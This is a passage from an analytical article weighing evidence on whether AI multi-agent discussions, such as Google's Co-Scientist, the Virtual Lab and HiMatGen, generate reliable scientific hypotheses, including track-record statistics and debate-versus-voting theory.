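| Simvastatin + disulfiram | Proposal | 3.29 | 4.75 |
| Dipyridamole + mebendazole | Proposal | 2.49 | 1.10 |
| Doxorubicin + cyclophosphamide | Positive control | 1.02 | Not retested |
| Furosemide + mebendazole | Proposal | 0.72 | Not retested |
| Disulfiram + hydroxychloroquine | Proposal | 0.60 | 1.08 |
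| Fulvestrant + palbociclib | Positive control | −2.59 | Not retested |

The other seven proposals scored between −1.36 and −4.84, and the negative controls scored −3.85 and −9.25. Three of the 12 proposals therefore beat both positive controls, which is the study's main result. The group then gave GPT-4 a summary of the results and asked for more pairs, this time allowing it to use the cancer drugs from the controls. Three of its four new pairs had positive scores, including one that contained the cancer drug fulvestrant. The group asked for a third set, and GPT-4 suggested three pairs, one of which had already scored negative in the first round.

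The positive controls were easy to beat. One of them, a pair of approved breast cancer drugs, scored worse than nine of the 12 proposals, so the score does not measure how well a treatment works in patients. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues describe the six pairs with positive scores in the first round as additive, a weaker effect than synergy.

A more serious gap is that the group tested no randomly chosen drug pairs. Twelve of the 18 non-control drugs harmed the cancer cells on their own, and disulfiram, one of the most toxic, was in four of the 12 proposals. If 40% of random pairs of similar drugs would have scored above zero, GPT-4's five out of 12 is about what chance would produce, but if only 5% would have, it is impressive. The experiment shows that some of the proposals were worth following up, but not how much better they were than random pairs.

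The best-scoring pair is the closest example here to Kekulé's dream. GPT-4 proposed the antifungal drug itraconazole to disrupt the cancer cells' membranes. Itraconazole probably disrupts fungal membranes by blocking production of ergosterol, which mammalian cells don't make. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether mammalian cells make ergosterol, it correctly answered no. GPT-4 gave the same faulty reason for combining itraconazole with the diabetes drug acarbose, a pair that scored −1.36. A reader who rejected both proposals because of the bad biology would have missed the highest score in the first round. But that score came from a single screen, and the pair was not among the three that the researchers retested.

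### Hallucination as raw material

Abdel-Rehim and colleagues call some hallucinations useful because a statement that does not follow from the training text may be a new hypothesis. Park and colleagues had made a similar point by comparing hallucinations to cosmic rays, which break DNA and cause cancer but also supply evolution with mutations. If they are right, suppressing hallucinations could also suppress some good scientific ideas.

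In *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect*, Rodríguez Álvarez (2026) built a system around this possibility. One model generates speculative ideas at a high temperature. A second criticises them using web searches, and a third condenses the criticism and passes it back. After eight rounds, a further step extracts and grades the surviving hypotheses. Rodríguez Álvarez compared the full system with direct prompting, with a model that revises its own answer, and with three versions that each lacked one component.

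Direct prompting was among the weakest methods on most measures, but the full system was not generally better than simple self-revision, which had the highest rate of hypotheses that were both "structurally valid" and highly novel. Rodríguez Álvarez thinks the full system is most useful where physical or legal limits could rule out an attractive idea, and concludes that hallucination is not useful by itself.

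Rodríguez Álvarez warns that the 180 runs form only three effective blocks of data. Two concern the same problem, removing salt from seawater, and the third concerns deadlock in a parliament. Ten repetitions of each condition show how much its output varies on those problems, but give little evidence of how it would do on others.

The measures also fall far short of laboratory testing. A language model graded feasibility as low, medium or high, a method Rodríguez Álvarez acknowledges is partly circular. The software could fall back on searching for words such as "experiment" or "simulation" to decide whether a hypothesis was testable. It measured novelty by how far a hypothesis's wording differed from that of hypotheses produced by direct prompting or self-revision, so a hypothesis already in a textbook could count as highly novel. These results show how the arrangement of models changes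 the text they produce, but nobody yet knows whether the hypotheses are any good.

### More ideas than tests

Alexander assumed that ideas were the scarce part of science. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues instead that most scientists have plenty of ideas and struggle to know which to pursue. In Popper's terms, AI has made conjectures easy to produce, but refuting them is still slow and costly because cells need time to grow and many scientists already have trouble getting time in the facilities they need.

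A survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain gives this view some support. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found that 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years. Hall also notes that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have over-represented frequent users of AI.

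A longer list of hypotheses does no harm by itself, and a laboratory with more good candidates than it can test is better off than one with none. The list's value depends on the quality of the hypotheses. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study had not looked at quality, though he suspected that many of the hypotheses were worth considering. The respondents were also describing their use of AI in general, so the survey doesn't show how many of the waiting hypotheses came from a chatbot.

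A model's ideas can do harm by taking the place of better ones. A laboratory that can run ten tests a year and has ten ideas of its own, each with a 5% chance of success, can expect one success every two years. Suppose a model then adds 90 ideas with a 1% chance each. At the prices used earlier, each of these has an expected gain of $5,000, so it is worth testing when considered alone. But if the laboratory can't tell the model's ideas from its own and picks ten of the hundred at random, the average chance of success falls to 1.4%, and it can expect one success about every seven years. The formula for expected gain omits this loss unless c includes the value of the test the laboratory could have run instead.

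Many laboratories could also end up testing similar ideas. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, gave 26 models the background and central puzzle of recent papers and asked them for hypotheses. Models without built-in reasoning produced ideas similar to one another's, while the reasoning models' ideas varied more. None of the models proposed "no effect" hypotheses as often as the papers' human authors did. A dialogue may therefore be a poor source of hypotheses that a popular treatment doesn't work, which can be among the most useful to test.

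*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found signs of narrowing across science as a whole. According to figures quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026), AI adoption reduced the range of topics scientists study by 4.63%, though scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers. The study covers all kinds of AI use, so it is only weak evidence about chatbots' suggestions. About half of the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

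Sorting the ideas well before testing them would reduce all of these problems. Bao and colleagues collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, who each judged hypotheses that models had derived from the scientist's own paper. When three AI systems rated the same hypotheses, their scores correlated only weakly with the scientists' (at most 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement). Existing automated methods did about as well as chance at picking which of two hypotheses a scientist had found more novel. A model that the group trained on the scientists' ratings did better. In biology, it matched the scientist's ranking of two hypotheses 69% of the time for novelty and 67% of the time for probability.

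But the scientists were rating untested ideas, and such ratings can change once someone carries the idea out. The scientists also gave higher probabilities to hypotheses that resembled their own, and were more willing to adopt them. A model that learned their preferences perfectly would also learn this preference for familiar hypotheses. To find out whether the model could pick true hypotheses, a laboratory would have to test some that it ranked low as well as those it ranked high.

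## The view that structured model discussions have earned some trust

People who put some trust in structured model discussions rely on success counts, which some research groups can now start to compile because they have tested enough of their systems' proposals. We believe a thermometer because people have checked others like it against known temperatures. Likewise, if a system's proposals have often passed tests, its next one deserves some belief before anyone tests it.

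### From a record to a probability

If a laboratory has tested n of a system's proposals and k have passed, k/n estimates the probability that the next one will pass. When n is small, statisticians often use Laplace's rule of succession instead, (k + 1)/(n + 2), which assumes that every success rate was equally likely before testing. The rule gives 57% for 3 passes in 5 tests and 60% for 300 in 500, but the second estimate is far more certain.

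Anyone who also knows the base rate can work out the likelihood ratio by rearranging Bayes' rule:

likelihood ratio = [h ÷ (1 − h)] ÷ [b ÷ (1 − b)].

Here h is the success rate of the system's proposals and b is the success rate of comparable proposals. If 30% of the system's proposals pass and 10% of comparable ones do, the odds ratio is about 3.9. The fact that the system proposed an idea is then some evidence for it, although any single proposal will probably fail.

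This calculation holds only if the next proposal comes from the same process as the earlier ones and the laboratory tested a fair sample of what the system produces. If the laboratory reported only the successes, even an unreliable system would appear to have a perfect record.

### Google's Co-Scientist

Gottweis and Natarajan (2025), in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*, announced a system of cooperating agents built on Google's language model Gemini 2.0. A scientist writes a research goal, and the agents work on it in a loop.

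1. A Generation agent proposes hypotheses. It searches the literature and also writes simulated debates among experts, each of which ends in a refined hypothesis.
2. A Reflection agent reviews them. It discards obviously flawed ones quickly, then searches the literature on the rest and judges their underlying assumptions one at a time.
3. A Ranking agent runs a tournament. Each hypothesis starts with 1,200 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use, and gains or loses points in matches against others. Matches between leading hypotheses take the form of a debate over several turns.
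4. An Evolution agent combines, simplifies or extends the leaders. The new versions enter the tournament beside the originals, so a bad revision can't replace a good hypothesis.
5. A Meta-review agent summarises recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round.

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* reports that, across 203 research goals, the system's hypotheses were rated higher the longer it ran. The ratings come from the model's own judgements, so the rise alone does not show that the hypotheses became more accurate. The paper supports the ratings by showing that higher-rated answers were more often correct on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, but those questions have known answers, unlike the open problems the system is meant for. On 11 open problems, experts ranked the outputs of four AI systems from 1 (best)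 to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this was only slightly better than the 2.5 each system would average if the experts had no preference.

The laboratory results are better evidence. For acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer, Co-Scientist's developers showed oncologists 30 top-ranked ideas for reusing existing drugs. The oncologists chose five drugs to test, and three inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The ideas were not all new, because one of the three drugs, binimetinib, had already shown limited efficacy in a clinical trial with heavily pretreated AML patients. Co-Scientist proposed giving it earlier in treatment.

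The developers then asked for drugs with no previous laboratory evidence against AML. Experts selected the top three for testing, and one, KIRA6, was active. It halved the growth of the leukaemia cell line KG-1a at 10 nanomolar, a very low concentration, but needed 180 nanomolar to do the same to a non-leukaemia line. The article presents this 18-fold gap as a promising sign. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so KIRA6 was less effective against them than against the non-leukaemia cells.

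Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. In one leukaemia cell line, the drugs mostly reinforced each other. In another, KG-1a, some reinforced each other and some interfered. In a separate project on liver scarring, experts selected three of the system's hypotheses about proteins that regulate gene activity. Drugs targeting the proteins in two of these hypotheses reduced scarring in lab-grown miniature liver tissue.

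In its best-known result, Co-Scientist worked on a question whose answer a group at Imperial College London had found but not yet published. The question was how certain mobile pieces of DNA, some of which carry antibiotic-resistance genes, get into so many species of bacteria. After two days, the system's top-ranked hypothesis was that these pieces of DNA interact with the tails of different phages, viruses that infect bacteria. This matched the group's main finding. It was a good test because the group had already found the answer, but it covered only one question.

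Co-Scientist had six successes in 11 tests, not counting the combinations and the phage question. Experts picked which proposals to test, but even if the 11 had been a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 23% to 83%. In the first leukaemia round, 25 of the 30 ideas went untested, so the success rate for the whole list could be anywhere from 10%, if all 25 would have failed, to 93%, if all would have worked.

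*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) proposes a suitably narrow description of the leukaemia result: the system generated candidates that received laboratory support in expert-guided settings. Similarly, *Scientific slop*, an article on AI and the integrity of genomic knowledge, calls Co-Scientist's successes preliminary.

### The Virtual Lab

In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies*, Swanson, Wu and colleagues (2025) organised their system around meetings. A "principal investigator" agent led a team of scientist agents, such as an immunologist and a computational biologist, while a critic agent looked for errors. In team meetings all the agents discussed an agenda, and in individual meetings one agent carried out a task such as writing code. A human researcher gave high-level feedback.

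The group asked the agents to design proteins that bind to recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery*, the agents chose nanobodies, which are smaller than ordinary antibodies and easier to design by computer. They started from four known nanobodies and set up a sequence of programs to improve them. ESM, a model trained on protein sequences, estimated which mutations were plausible. AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how each mutant would fit against the virus's spike protein, and Rosetta estimated how strongly it would bind. A weighted score combined the results.

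This procedure produced 92 designs, which human researchers made and tested. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, report that bacteria produced more than 90% of them as soluble proteins, a sign that the mutations had not ruined their structure. Two designs gained the ability to bind to new variants, one to both JN.1 and KP.3, and the other to JN.1, which its parent did not bind at all. Both also bound well to the original strain.

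Two out of 92 is about 2%. The group had no comparison showing how many randomly mutated nanobodies, or mutants from an ordinary design program, would have gained the same ability, so it is unclear whether that rate is good. Stanford University (2025) reports that the researchers found in further tests that the nanobodies did not bind to targets other than the spike protein, and that they began studying their use in a vaccine. Kim and colleagues point out that researchers still need to find out whether the nanobodies neutralise the virus and are safe.

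A public review of the preprint, *The Virtual Lab*, also criticized the group for trying the system on only one problem and for not comparing it with ChatGPT alone or with the same prompts without the team structure. People had corrected basic errors in file handling and prompted the system at each stage. The agents wrote about 99% of the words in the project, but that share is a poor measure of how much they contributed to its success, since a person can fix a failing program with one line.

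### A hundred model investigators

*Scaling LLM Agents for Materials Design through Hierarchical Collective Reasoning* (Choi and Jung, September 2026) combines a much larger discussion with computed evidence. Its system, HiMatGen, has 100 "investigators", all running on GPT-5.6 Terra. They work in groups of five called pods, with two pods for each of ten fields such as bonding, synthesis and defects. Each field also has a representative with software that can build crystal structures and estimate their properties. The investigators propose and discuss ideas, and the representatives test them by computer and consult one another. There are three rounds of testing, and the results go back to the pods between rounds.

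In one exchange, the agents' discussion suggested a useful comparison, and calculations provided the evidence. The agents were designing an insulating material from barium, scandium, titanium, oxygen and fluorine. The first design placed fluorine next to scandium. A question from one representative to another led to a version with fluorine between two titanium atoms, and a pod then asked for a control with fluorine between two scandium atoms. In the software's calculations, all three versions met the targets, but the titanium version was less stable and passed only a looser stability threshold.

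Choi and Jung ran each method once on six chemical systems, such as aluminium–copper–magnesium, and counted the structures that were stable, unique and novel. A structure counted as stable if its computed energy was no more than 0.10 electronvolts per atom above that of the most stable known alternative, unique if it differed from the method's other structures, and novel if it matched nothing in a large database or among the reference structures supplied. The table gives averages per chemical system. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

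| Method | Structures proposed | Stable, unique and novel | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiMatGen, 100 investigators | 36.67 | 8.00 | 22% |
| One agent, GPT-6 Astra | 19.00 | 4.83 | 25% |
| One agent, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.33 | 4.17 | 78% |
| One agent, GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.50 | 2.50 | 71% |
| 100 independent proposals, then one agent | 3.83 | 1.67 | 44% |

HiMatGen found the most structures, more even than the single agent running on Astra, a stronger model. But its success rate was the lowest in the table. This rate somewhat understates reliability when a method proposes near-duplicates, since each set of duplicates counts once. A materials group that wants many candidates has reason to prefer HiMatGen, but one that wants a particular proposal it can trust would do better with one from the single Sol agent. The track-record argument depends on the success rate, not on the total number of successes,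 which measures productivity.

The advantage in numbers also varied between problems. On caesium–tin–bromine, the single Sol and Astra agents each found five qualifying structures, and HiMatGen found three. When the goal was a light, stiff material, Astra found seven and HiMatGen two. HiMatGen did best on lead-free halides, a family of materials with possible uses in solar cells, with 17 successes against Astra's eight. But those 17 structures had eight distinct chemical compositions among them, and the software assigns the same band gap, the task's target property, to every structure with the same composition.

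All of these successes are computer predictions. During the search, the representatives could consult the same predictive models that Choi and Jung used to score the final structures, so some structures may have scored well because of errors in the models. Choi and Jung call for experiments and more accurate calculations to establish whether the materials are stable, can be made and work as predicted.

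### A campaign with 1,320 designs

The largest laboratory record comes from Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). The company asked two of its models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, to design small proteins that bind to target proteins. The models picked the binding sites, ran publicly available design and structure-prediction programs, and selected 30 designs for each target. People approved access requests and kept the computers running but gave no scientific guidance after the initial prompt of about 30,000 tokens. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs.

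Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their target, or about 27%. The models produced at least one binding design for 14 of the 15 targets. Anthropic excluded a sixteenth target because the protein clumped and stuck to other things, which made the data inconclusive. When the models worked on all targets in one 48-hour session, 22.6% of Opus 4.8's designs and 26.7% of Mythos Preview's bound. When Mythos Preview worked on one target at a time, 35.1% of its designs bound.

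Anthropic calculated from a public database that 10 to 15% of designs bind in a typical protein design campaign today. If that is the right comparison, the formula above gives a likelihood ratio between 2.1 and 3.3. This compares Claude's designs with other designers' work rather than with random proteins, which would almost never bind. The comparison is rough because the database covers other targets and budgets, and Anthropic allowed up to 12,500 hours of computing on high-end AI chips for each 48-hour session. A direct comparison exists for one target, RBX1, where 40% of Mythos Preview's designs bound, against 3.7% of entries in a competition that Adaptyv Bio had run, although the entrants may have had much less computing power.

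The test measured binding, so it did not show whether the proteins had a useful biological effect, such as blocking a signal in a living cell. Many successful drugs work by binding, but Anthropic describes a strong binder as only the first step towards a drug.

### How much of the success came from the conversation

The binder campaign has the best record of the four but provides the weakest evidence for trusting discussions between models. Anthropic describes Claude operating specialist software, with no panel of model scientists debating the designs. The campaign's success shows that a language model can run a productive search without a staged discussion. Trusting a new binder from this process means trusting the model, design programs and filters together.

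In the Virtual Lab, the agents chose nanobodies, the starting proteins and the software through discussion, and the software then predicted which mutants would bind. The two successes therefore support the agents' judgement about how to search more directly than the claims agents might make in a meeting. Kim and colleagues report that teams with specialist roles and critics produced coherent strategies, while generic agents argued repetitively and often failed to settle on a strategy. That is a reason to assign roles, but the study compared the teams' discussions, not the binding results each team would have achieved.

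Co-Scientist's developers tried to measure what each part of the system contributed by removing or changing parts. Literature search made the clearest difference. They gave the Reflection agent ideas from published papers, which should have scored low for novelty. The agent's average score for these ideas was 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it. Reviewing the ideas without search, the agent had overrated their novelty, and it corrected this mistake when it could consult papers the model had not written.

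The benefit of the system's internal criticism was smaller. The developers had the system try to rediscover the hypotheses of 200 recent biology papers that the model had not seen in training, then checked whether its reviews scored correct answers higher than incorrect ones. According to the supplement to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, the ordinary reviews scored 0.521, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the Meta-review agent's guidance raised this to 0.597, which means the system scored a correct hypothesis higher than an incorrect one about 60% of the time. This is probably the closest published measure of how well such a discussion recognises true hypotheses that are new to it, and it suggests a likelihood ratio only modestly above one.

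Revision and debate had mixed results. On GPQA, revising the answers raised the share that were correct from 70.9% to 75.4%, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from −2 to 11 percentage points, so the gain may have been due to chance. Having the Ranking agent stage a debate between two answers, instead of simply choosing one, did not improve its overall accuracy with one version of Gemini but did with a newer version. With both versions, debate helped in matches between top-rated answers and made the result depend less on which answer came first. These are useful improvements to a ranking procedure, but GPQA consists of questions that people have already answered.

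HiMatGen has the most relevant control, in which a single agent developed 100 independent proposals. That agent found 1.67 qualifying structures per chemical system, compared with 8.00 for the full discussion. But the full discussion also had ten representatives using the software instead of one, and ran for an average of 93 minutes instead of 22. Some of the gain could have come from ten agents testing more structures. Controlled experiments on debate rounds hold more of these factors fixed, so they are a better guide to what discussion adds.

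Human selection is the hardest contribution to measure. In the leukaemia work, an expert spent less than an hour writing the prompt and about three hours choosing candidates. This was a small share of the total labour, but the choice determined which proposals were reported. In a separate study, nine cancer specialists gave high ratings to 78 of Co-Scientist's drug proposals, after a clinician had removed those that seemed implausible or unlikely to succeed. Co-Scientist's developers acknowledge that this screening may have raised the ratings.

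### Whether a record in one field carries over to another

A track record is evidence of reliability only under conditions like those in which it was collected. A mercury thermometer with a perfect record in a kitchen is useless in the coldest parts of Antarctica, because mercury freezes at −39 °C. Nobody yet knows how wide a range of conditions the record of structured model discussions covers.

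Even within the narrow task of the binder campaign, the hit rate ranged from zero to 90% depending on the target. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, whose smooth surface offers little to hold, was confirmed as a binder. The overall hit rate of 27% would therefore badly overstate the next design's chance of binding that protein. Including the failures makes the record more useful, because a laboratory can use the rate for whichever of the 15 targets most resembles its own.

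Extending trust to a different field is riskier. Good prediction software exists for designing binders, and a laboratory can test hundreds of designs in the same way. A system that did well there might have no comparable software for predicting whether a new food will keep its texture or explaining why a disease progresses, yet it would write just as fluently about them. Co-Scientist has succeeded on three quite different biomedical problems, which is some evidence of breadth, but there are too few results on each to estimate separate success rates.

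A track record also doesn't automatically carry over to a new version of the model. In the binder campaign, Opus 4.8 designed working binders for TNFα, an inflammatory protein that several expert groups had struggled with, but the generally more capable Mythos Preview failed. Anthropic doesn't know why. Co-Scientist's published tests used Gemini 2.0, and its developers expect better results from later models. They may well be right on average, but a laboratory that replaced Opus 4.8 with Mythos Preview would have lost an ability that the older model had demonstrated.

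### What a usable track record needs

All four projects disclosed some failures. Co-Scientist's developers named the drugs that did little, Choi and Jung reported the tasks that HiMatGen lost, and Anthropic released its data along with its prompts. The evidence is still selective, because people choose which proposals to test and which projects to publish. A group whose system found nothing has little reason to publish, so published systems probably have better records than the typical system of their kind.

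The remedy is to log every proposal, with its rank and the criterion for success, before the first test. KIRA6, for example, passes if the criterion is inhibiting some leukaemia cells at a low concentration, but fails if the criterion is being more effective against all four leukaemia lines than against the non-leukaemia cells. Both criteria are reasonable, so someone who chooses after seeing the results can pick the one that makes them look better. Logging the whole list would also let researchers test a random sample of the proposals that experts reject, so they could assess the system's judgement separately from the experts'.

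A reported success rate also needs to specify what counts as success and whether it is measured per design or per target. More than 90% of the Virtual Lab's designs produced a soluble protein, but only 2% bound to a new variant. Anthropic's figures of 14 out of 15 targets and 354 out of 1,320 designs are both correct, but only the second estimates the chance that a given design will work, because success on a target requires just one hit among many attempts. If each design independently had a 5% chance of binding, 90 designs would produce at least one binder 99% of the time.

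Finally, the record needs a comparison group that goes through the same tests. For a drug system, experts could choose ideas from a mixed list without knowing whether each came from the model discussion, a single prompt or other researchers. The single prompt should use the same model, software and computing time as the discussion, so that the comparison shows what the discussion itself contributes. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 40 tests per group if the success rates were 60% and 30%, and about 200 per group if they were 20% and 10%. Co-Scientist's eight single-drug tests fall far short of either number, while a campaign on the scale of Anthropic's could reach both.

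## Whether more turns and self-criticism make a claim more likely to be true

If the speakers in a dialogue consult nothing outside the conversation, extra turns can only rework what the model already holds, because every turn comes from that same model. This is true even of a dialogue that runs for fifty turns with a critic objecting at every stage, although it looks better tested than one that stops after two. Some sceptics conclude that the extra turns cannot add any support for a claim. Their argument rests on a theorem and identifies a real limit, but their conclusion goes too far.

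### The limit on a closed conversation

The theorem is the data-processing inequality, from information theory. Let W be some fact about the world, such as whether a composite is stronger than silk. Let M be the model together with its instructions, and T the transcript it generates. Without measurements, searches or human help, the world affects the transcript only through the model, so W → M → T. It follows that

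I(W; T) ≤ I(W; M).

Here I(W; M) is the mutual information between W and M, the average number of bits by which knowing M reduces uncertainty about W. In words, the transcript cannot hold more information about the composite than the model and its instructions do. Picking tokens at random does not raise this limit, because the software's random numbers are unrelated to the composite.

Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and that making the best possible use of all the information in the model would give the correct verdict 60% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. The model then contains about 0.03 bits of the one bit needed to settle the question. A reader who had only the transcript could not do better than 60% on average, however long the dialogue. A literature search, a simulation or a hint from a person would add outside information to the transcript and remove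 the limit. That may be why literature search made the clearest difference to the reviews in Google's Co-Scientist.

One reply is that the inequality compares the transcript with what the model knows, not with what the reader knows. A reader with background knowledge R gains I(W; T | R), the information that the transcript adds to R, which can be well above zero when the model was trained on papers the reader hasn't seen. The physicists who learned about magnon-mediated superconductivity from GPT-4 gained in this way. For a claim that nobody has tested, the reader gains only if the model's training data includes relevant material that the reader doesn't know.

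Another reply is that thinking can be worthwhile even when it adds no information in this technical sense. The number 8,633 fixes its two prime factors, 89 and 97, so naming them adds zero bits, but someone who wants the factors still has to find them. Similarly, the axioms of a mathematical theory fix its theorems, but mathematicians learn a great deal from proofs. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing out intermediate steps can let it reach conclusions it could not have produced at once. A critic's turn might also expose a contradiction between two things the model wrote.

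Both replies seem right, so the question is empirical. A model's first answer may be much worse than the best answer one could get from it, and more turns could close some of that gap. They should help most with claims that follow from known premises, such as the result of a unit conversion. The strength of a material nobody has made also follows from physics in principle, but a model does not carry out that calculation in a few pages of dialogue.

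### Debate and voting

Researchers have mostly studied the effect of extra turns through multi-agent debate on questions with known answers. A debate collects several answers and lets the agents influence one another. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separates these two effects with a mathematical model and experiments.

In their mathematical model, each agent has a list of weights, one for every possible answer, and gives an answer with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. After each round, the agent reads the group's answers, including its own, and adds one to an answer's weight for each agent that gave it. (The weights are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, and Bayes' rule updates such a distribution in exactly this way.)

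Suppose an agent has a weight of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so that it is right 60% of the time. It reads five answers from agents with the same beliefs. On average three of the five are right, so its weights become 6 and 4, and its chance of being right is still 60%. Single debates vary. If all five answers are right, its belief in the right answer rises to 80%, and if all five are wrong, it falls to 30%, but these movements cancel out on average. The general result is

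E[pₜ | beliefs after round t − 1] = pₜ₋₁,

where pₜ is the agent's belief in the right answer at round t. A quantity with this property is called a martingale, and a gambler's money in a series of fair bets is the standard example. The result holds when an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, as it does for copies of one model that start alike and all read each other.

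Taking a majority vote on the same five answers works better. The majority is right if at least three of the five answers are right, which has a probability of 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078, or about 68%. If the five agents read one another's answers once before voting, the majority is right about 67% of the time. This is slightly worse than voting straight away, because agents that have read the same answers are more likely to be wrong at the same time.

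Voting works only if the right answer is the one the model is most likely to give. If each agent is right 40% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time. Choi and colleagues prove that if each agent is more likely to give the right answer than any other, a large enough vote almost always picks it. A vote therefore finds the model's most likely answer, and with an untested claim, nobody knows whether that answer is true.

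Agents in the mathematical model only count answers, while real agents also read one another's reasons, which could change the result. Choi and colleagues therefore ran debates among five agents on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine and formal logic. They tried three ways of connecting the agents, with two, three or five rounds. The agents' average accuracy barely changed from round to round, as the theorem predicts. The table shows accuracy averaged over the benchmarks.

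| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best debate variant | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The Qwen result depends heavily on the arithmetic benchmark, where voting was right 99% of the time and the debate variant with the best average was right 76% of the time. Without arithmetic, both methods average about 73% with Qwen, and voting leads by about two points with Llama. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that debate is generally harmful, but they suggest that most of its apparent benefit comes from asking the model several times.

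These models were small even when the paper came out, but the larger Qwen2.5-32B gave similar results on two benchmarks. Voting scored 94.3% on school mathematics and the best debate scored 94.0%, and the two tied at 86.7% on commonsense completion. Giving the agents different personas, such as a doctor and a psychologist, produced one of the better results for debate, 84.2% on medical questions against 82.4% for voting. On school mathematics, where the personas included a lawyer and an economist, debate scored 89.0% against 93.7% for voting.

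Choi and colleagues also showed how much debate could achieve if agents kept their correct answers. When they locked in an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, accuracy in formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. Locking in answers this way requires someone who already knows the correct one. A practical substitute, in which agents sometimes copied the previous round's majority, raised Qwen's average to 76.3%, just below its average from voting without debate.

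### What can tilt a debate towards the truth

The theorem describes a debate in which right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. Several papers published in 2026 examine debates in which they are not.

*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a "private critique", the agent's own judgement of the arguments it has just read. Suppose this critique adds a weight of 2 in the earlier example. If 80% of that weight goes to the right answer, the agent's expected belief in that answer rises from 60% to 63%. If 60% does, it stays at 60%, and if 40% does, it falls to 57%. So self-criticism helps only when it favours the right answer more strongly than the agent already did.

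The benefit also shrinks with each round. Under the assumptions of Liu and colleagues, the guaranteed gain from a steadily useful critique grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, because every new piece of evidence joins a larger pile. Meanwhile, the agents read increasingly similar text and their answers become more correlated. If ρ is the correlation between answers, a group of N agents is worth only

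N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two. A debate can therefore improve for a round or two and then get worse.

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers and started the debate with the five that differed most. This raised the share of debates in which at least one agent began with the right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. They also trained agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 and to take account of the confidence of others. If confident answers are more often right, the expected belief in the right answer rises over the rounds. In the earlier example, counting each right answer one and a half times would raise the agent's expected belief from 60% to about 65%.

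Together, the two changes raised Qwen's accuracy on GPQA, the set of hard science questions that Co-Scientist's developers used, to 36.1%, compared with 33.5% for voting and 33.9% for ordinary debate. Llama scored 35.2%, compared with 29.0% for voting. The comparison isn't quite even, since sampling ten answers takes more computation than sampling five. In ordinary debates, the variety of the first answers was barely correlated with how much debate helped (0.07 and 0.02).

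A 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues states that debate can beat voting if at least one of the first responses fits the truth clearly better than any alternative. This appears to contradict the theorem in *Debate or Vote*, but *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two theorems assume different conditions. Discussion can spread a clearly better response to the other agents, but if nothing distinguishes the right answer, it changes their opinions without making them more likely to be right.

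Yoa and colleagues then built a system in which a leading agent consults others only when its token probabilities suggest low confidence. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the system got 87.2% right, compared with 80.0% for one agent, 86.4% for a vote among seven answers and 74.8% for a debate among three agents. But on the hardest problems, ordinary debate with GPT-4.1-mini beat voting by 86.4% to 84.7%. Debate can evidently help, but how much depends on the model and the questions.

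All these improvements depend on some signal that correlates with correctness. Both Liu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues trained models to produce or use such a signal by rewarding correct answers to questions with answer keys. A laboratory studying an untested material has no answer key, so to rely on such a model it must assume that judgement learned on solved problems carries over to unsolved ones. The gain on GPQA, which the training did not include, suggests only that this judgement carries over to other solved problems.

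### Inventions have no list of answers to vote on

Voting requires answers that can match, but five agents asked to invent a packaging material may describe five different ones. Software could group proposals with similar meanings and count the groups, as Choi and colleagues suggest. But the most common proposal is likely to be the most familiar one, so this method would tend to discard novel ideas. A vote makes more sense on a definite question about one proposal, such as whether the material will dissolve in water. Such a vote identifies the model's most frequent answer more reliably than a single response does, but its value still depends on how often the model's most frequent answers to such questions are right.

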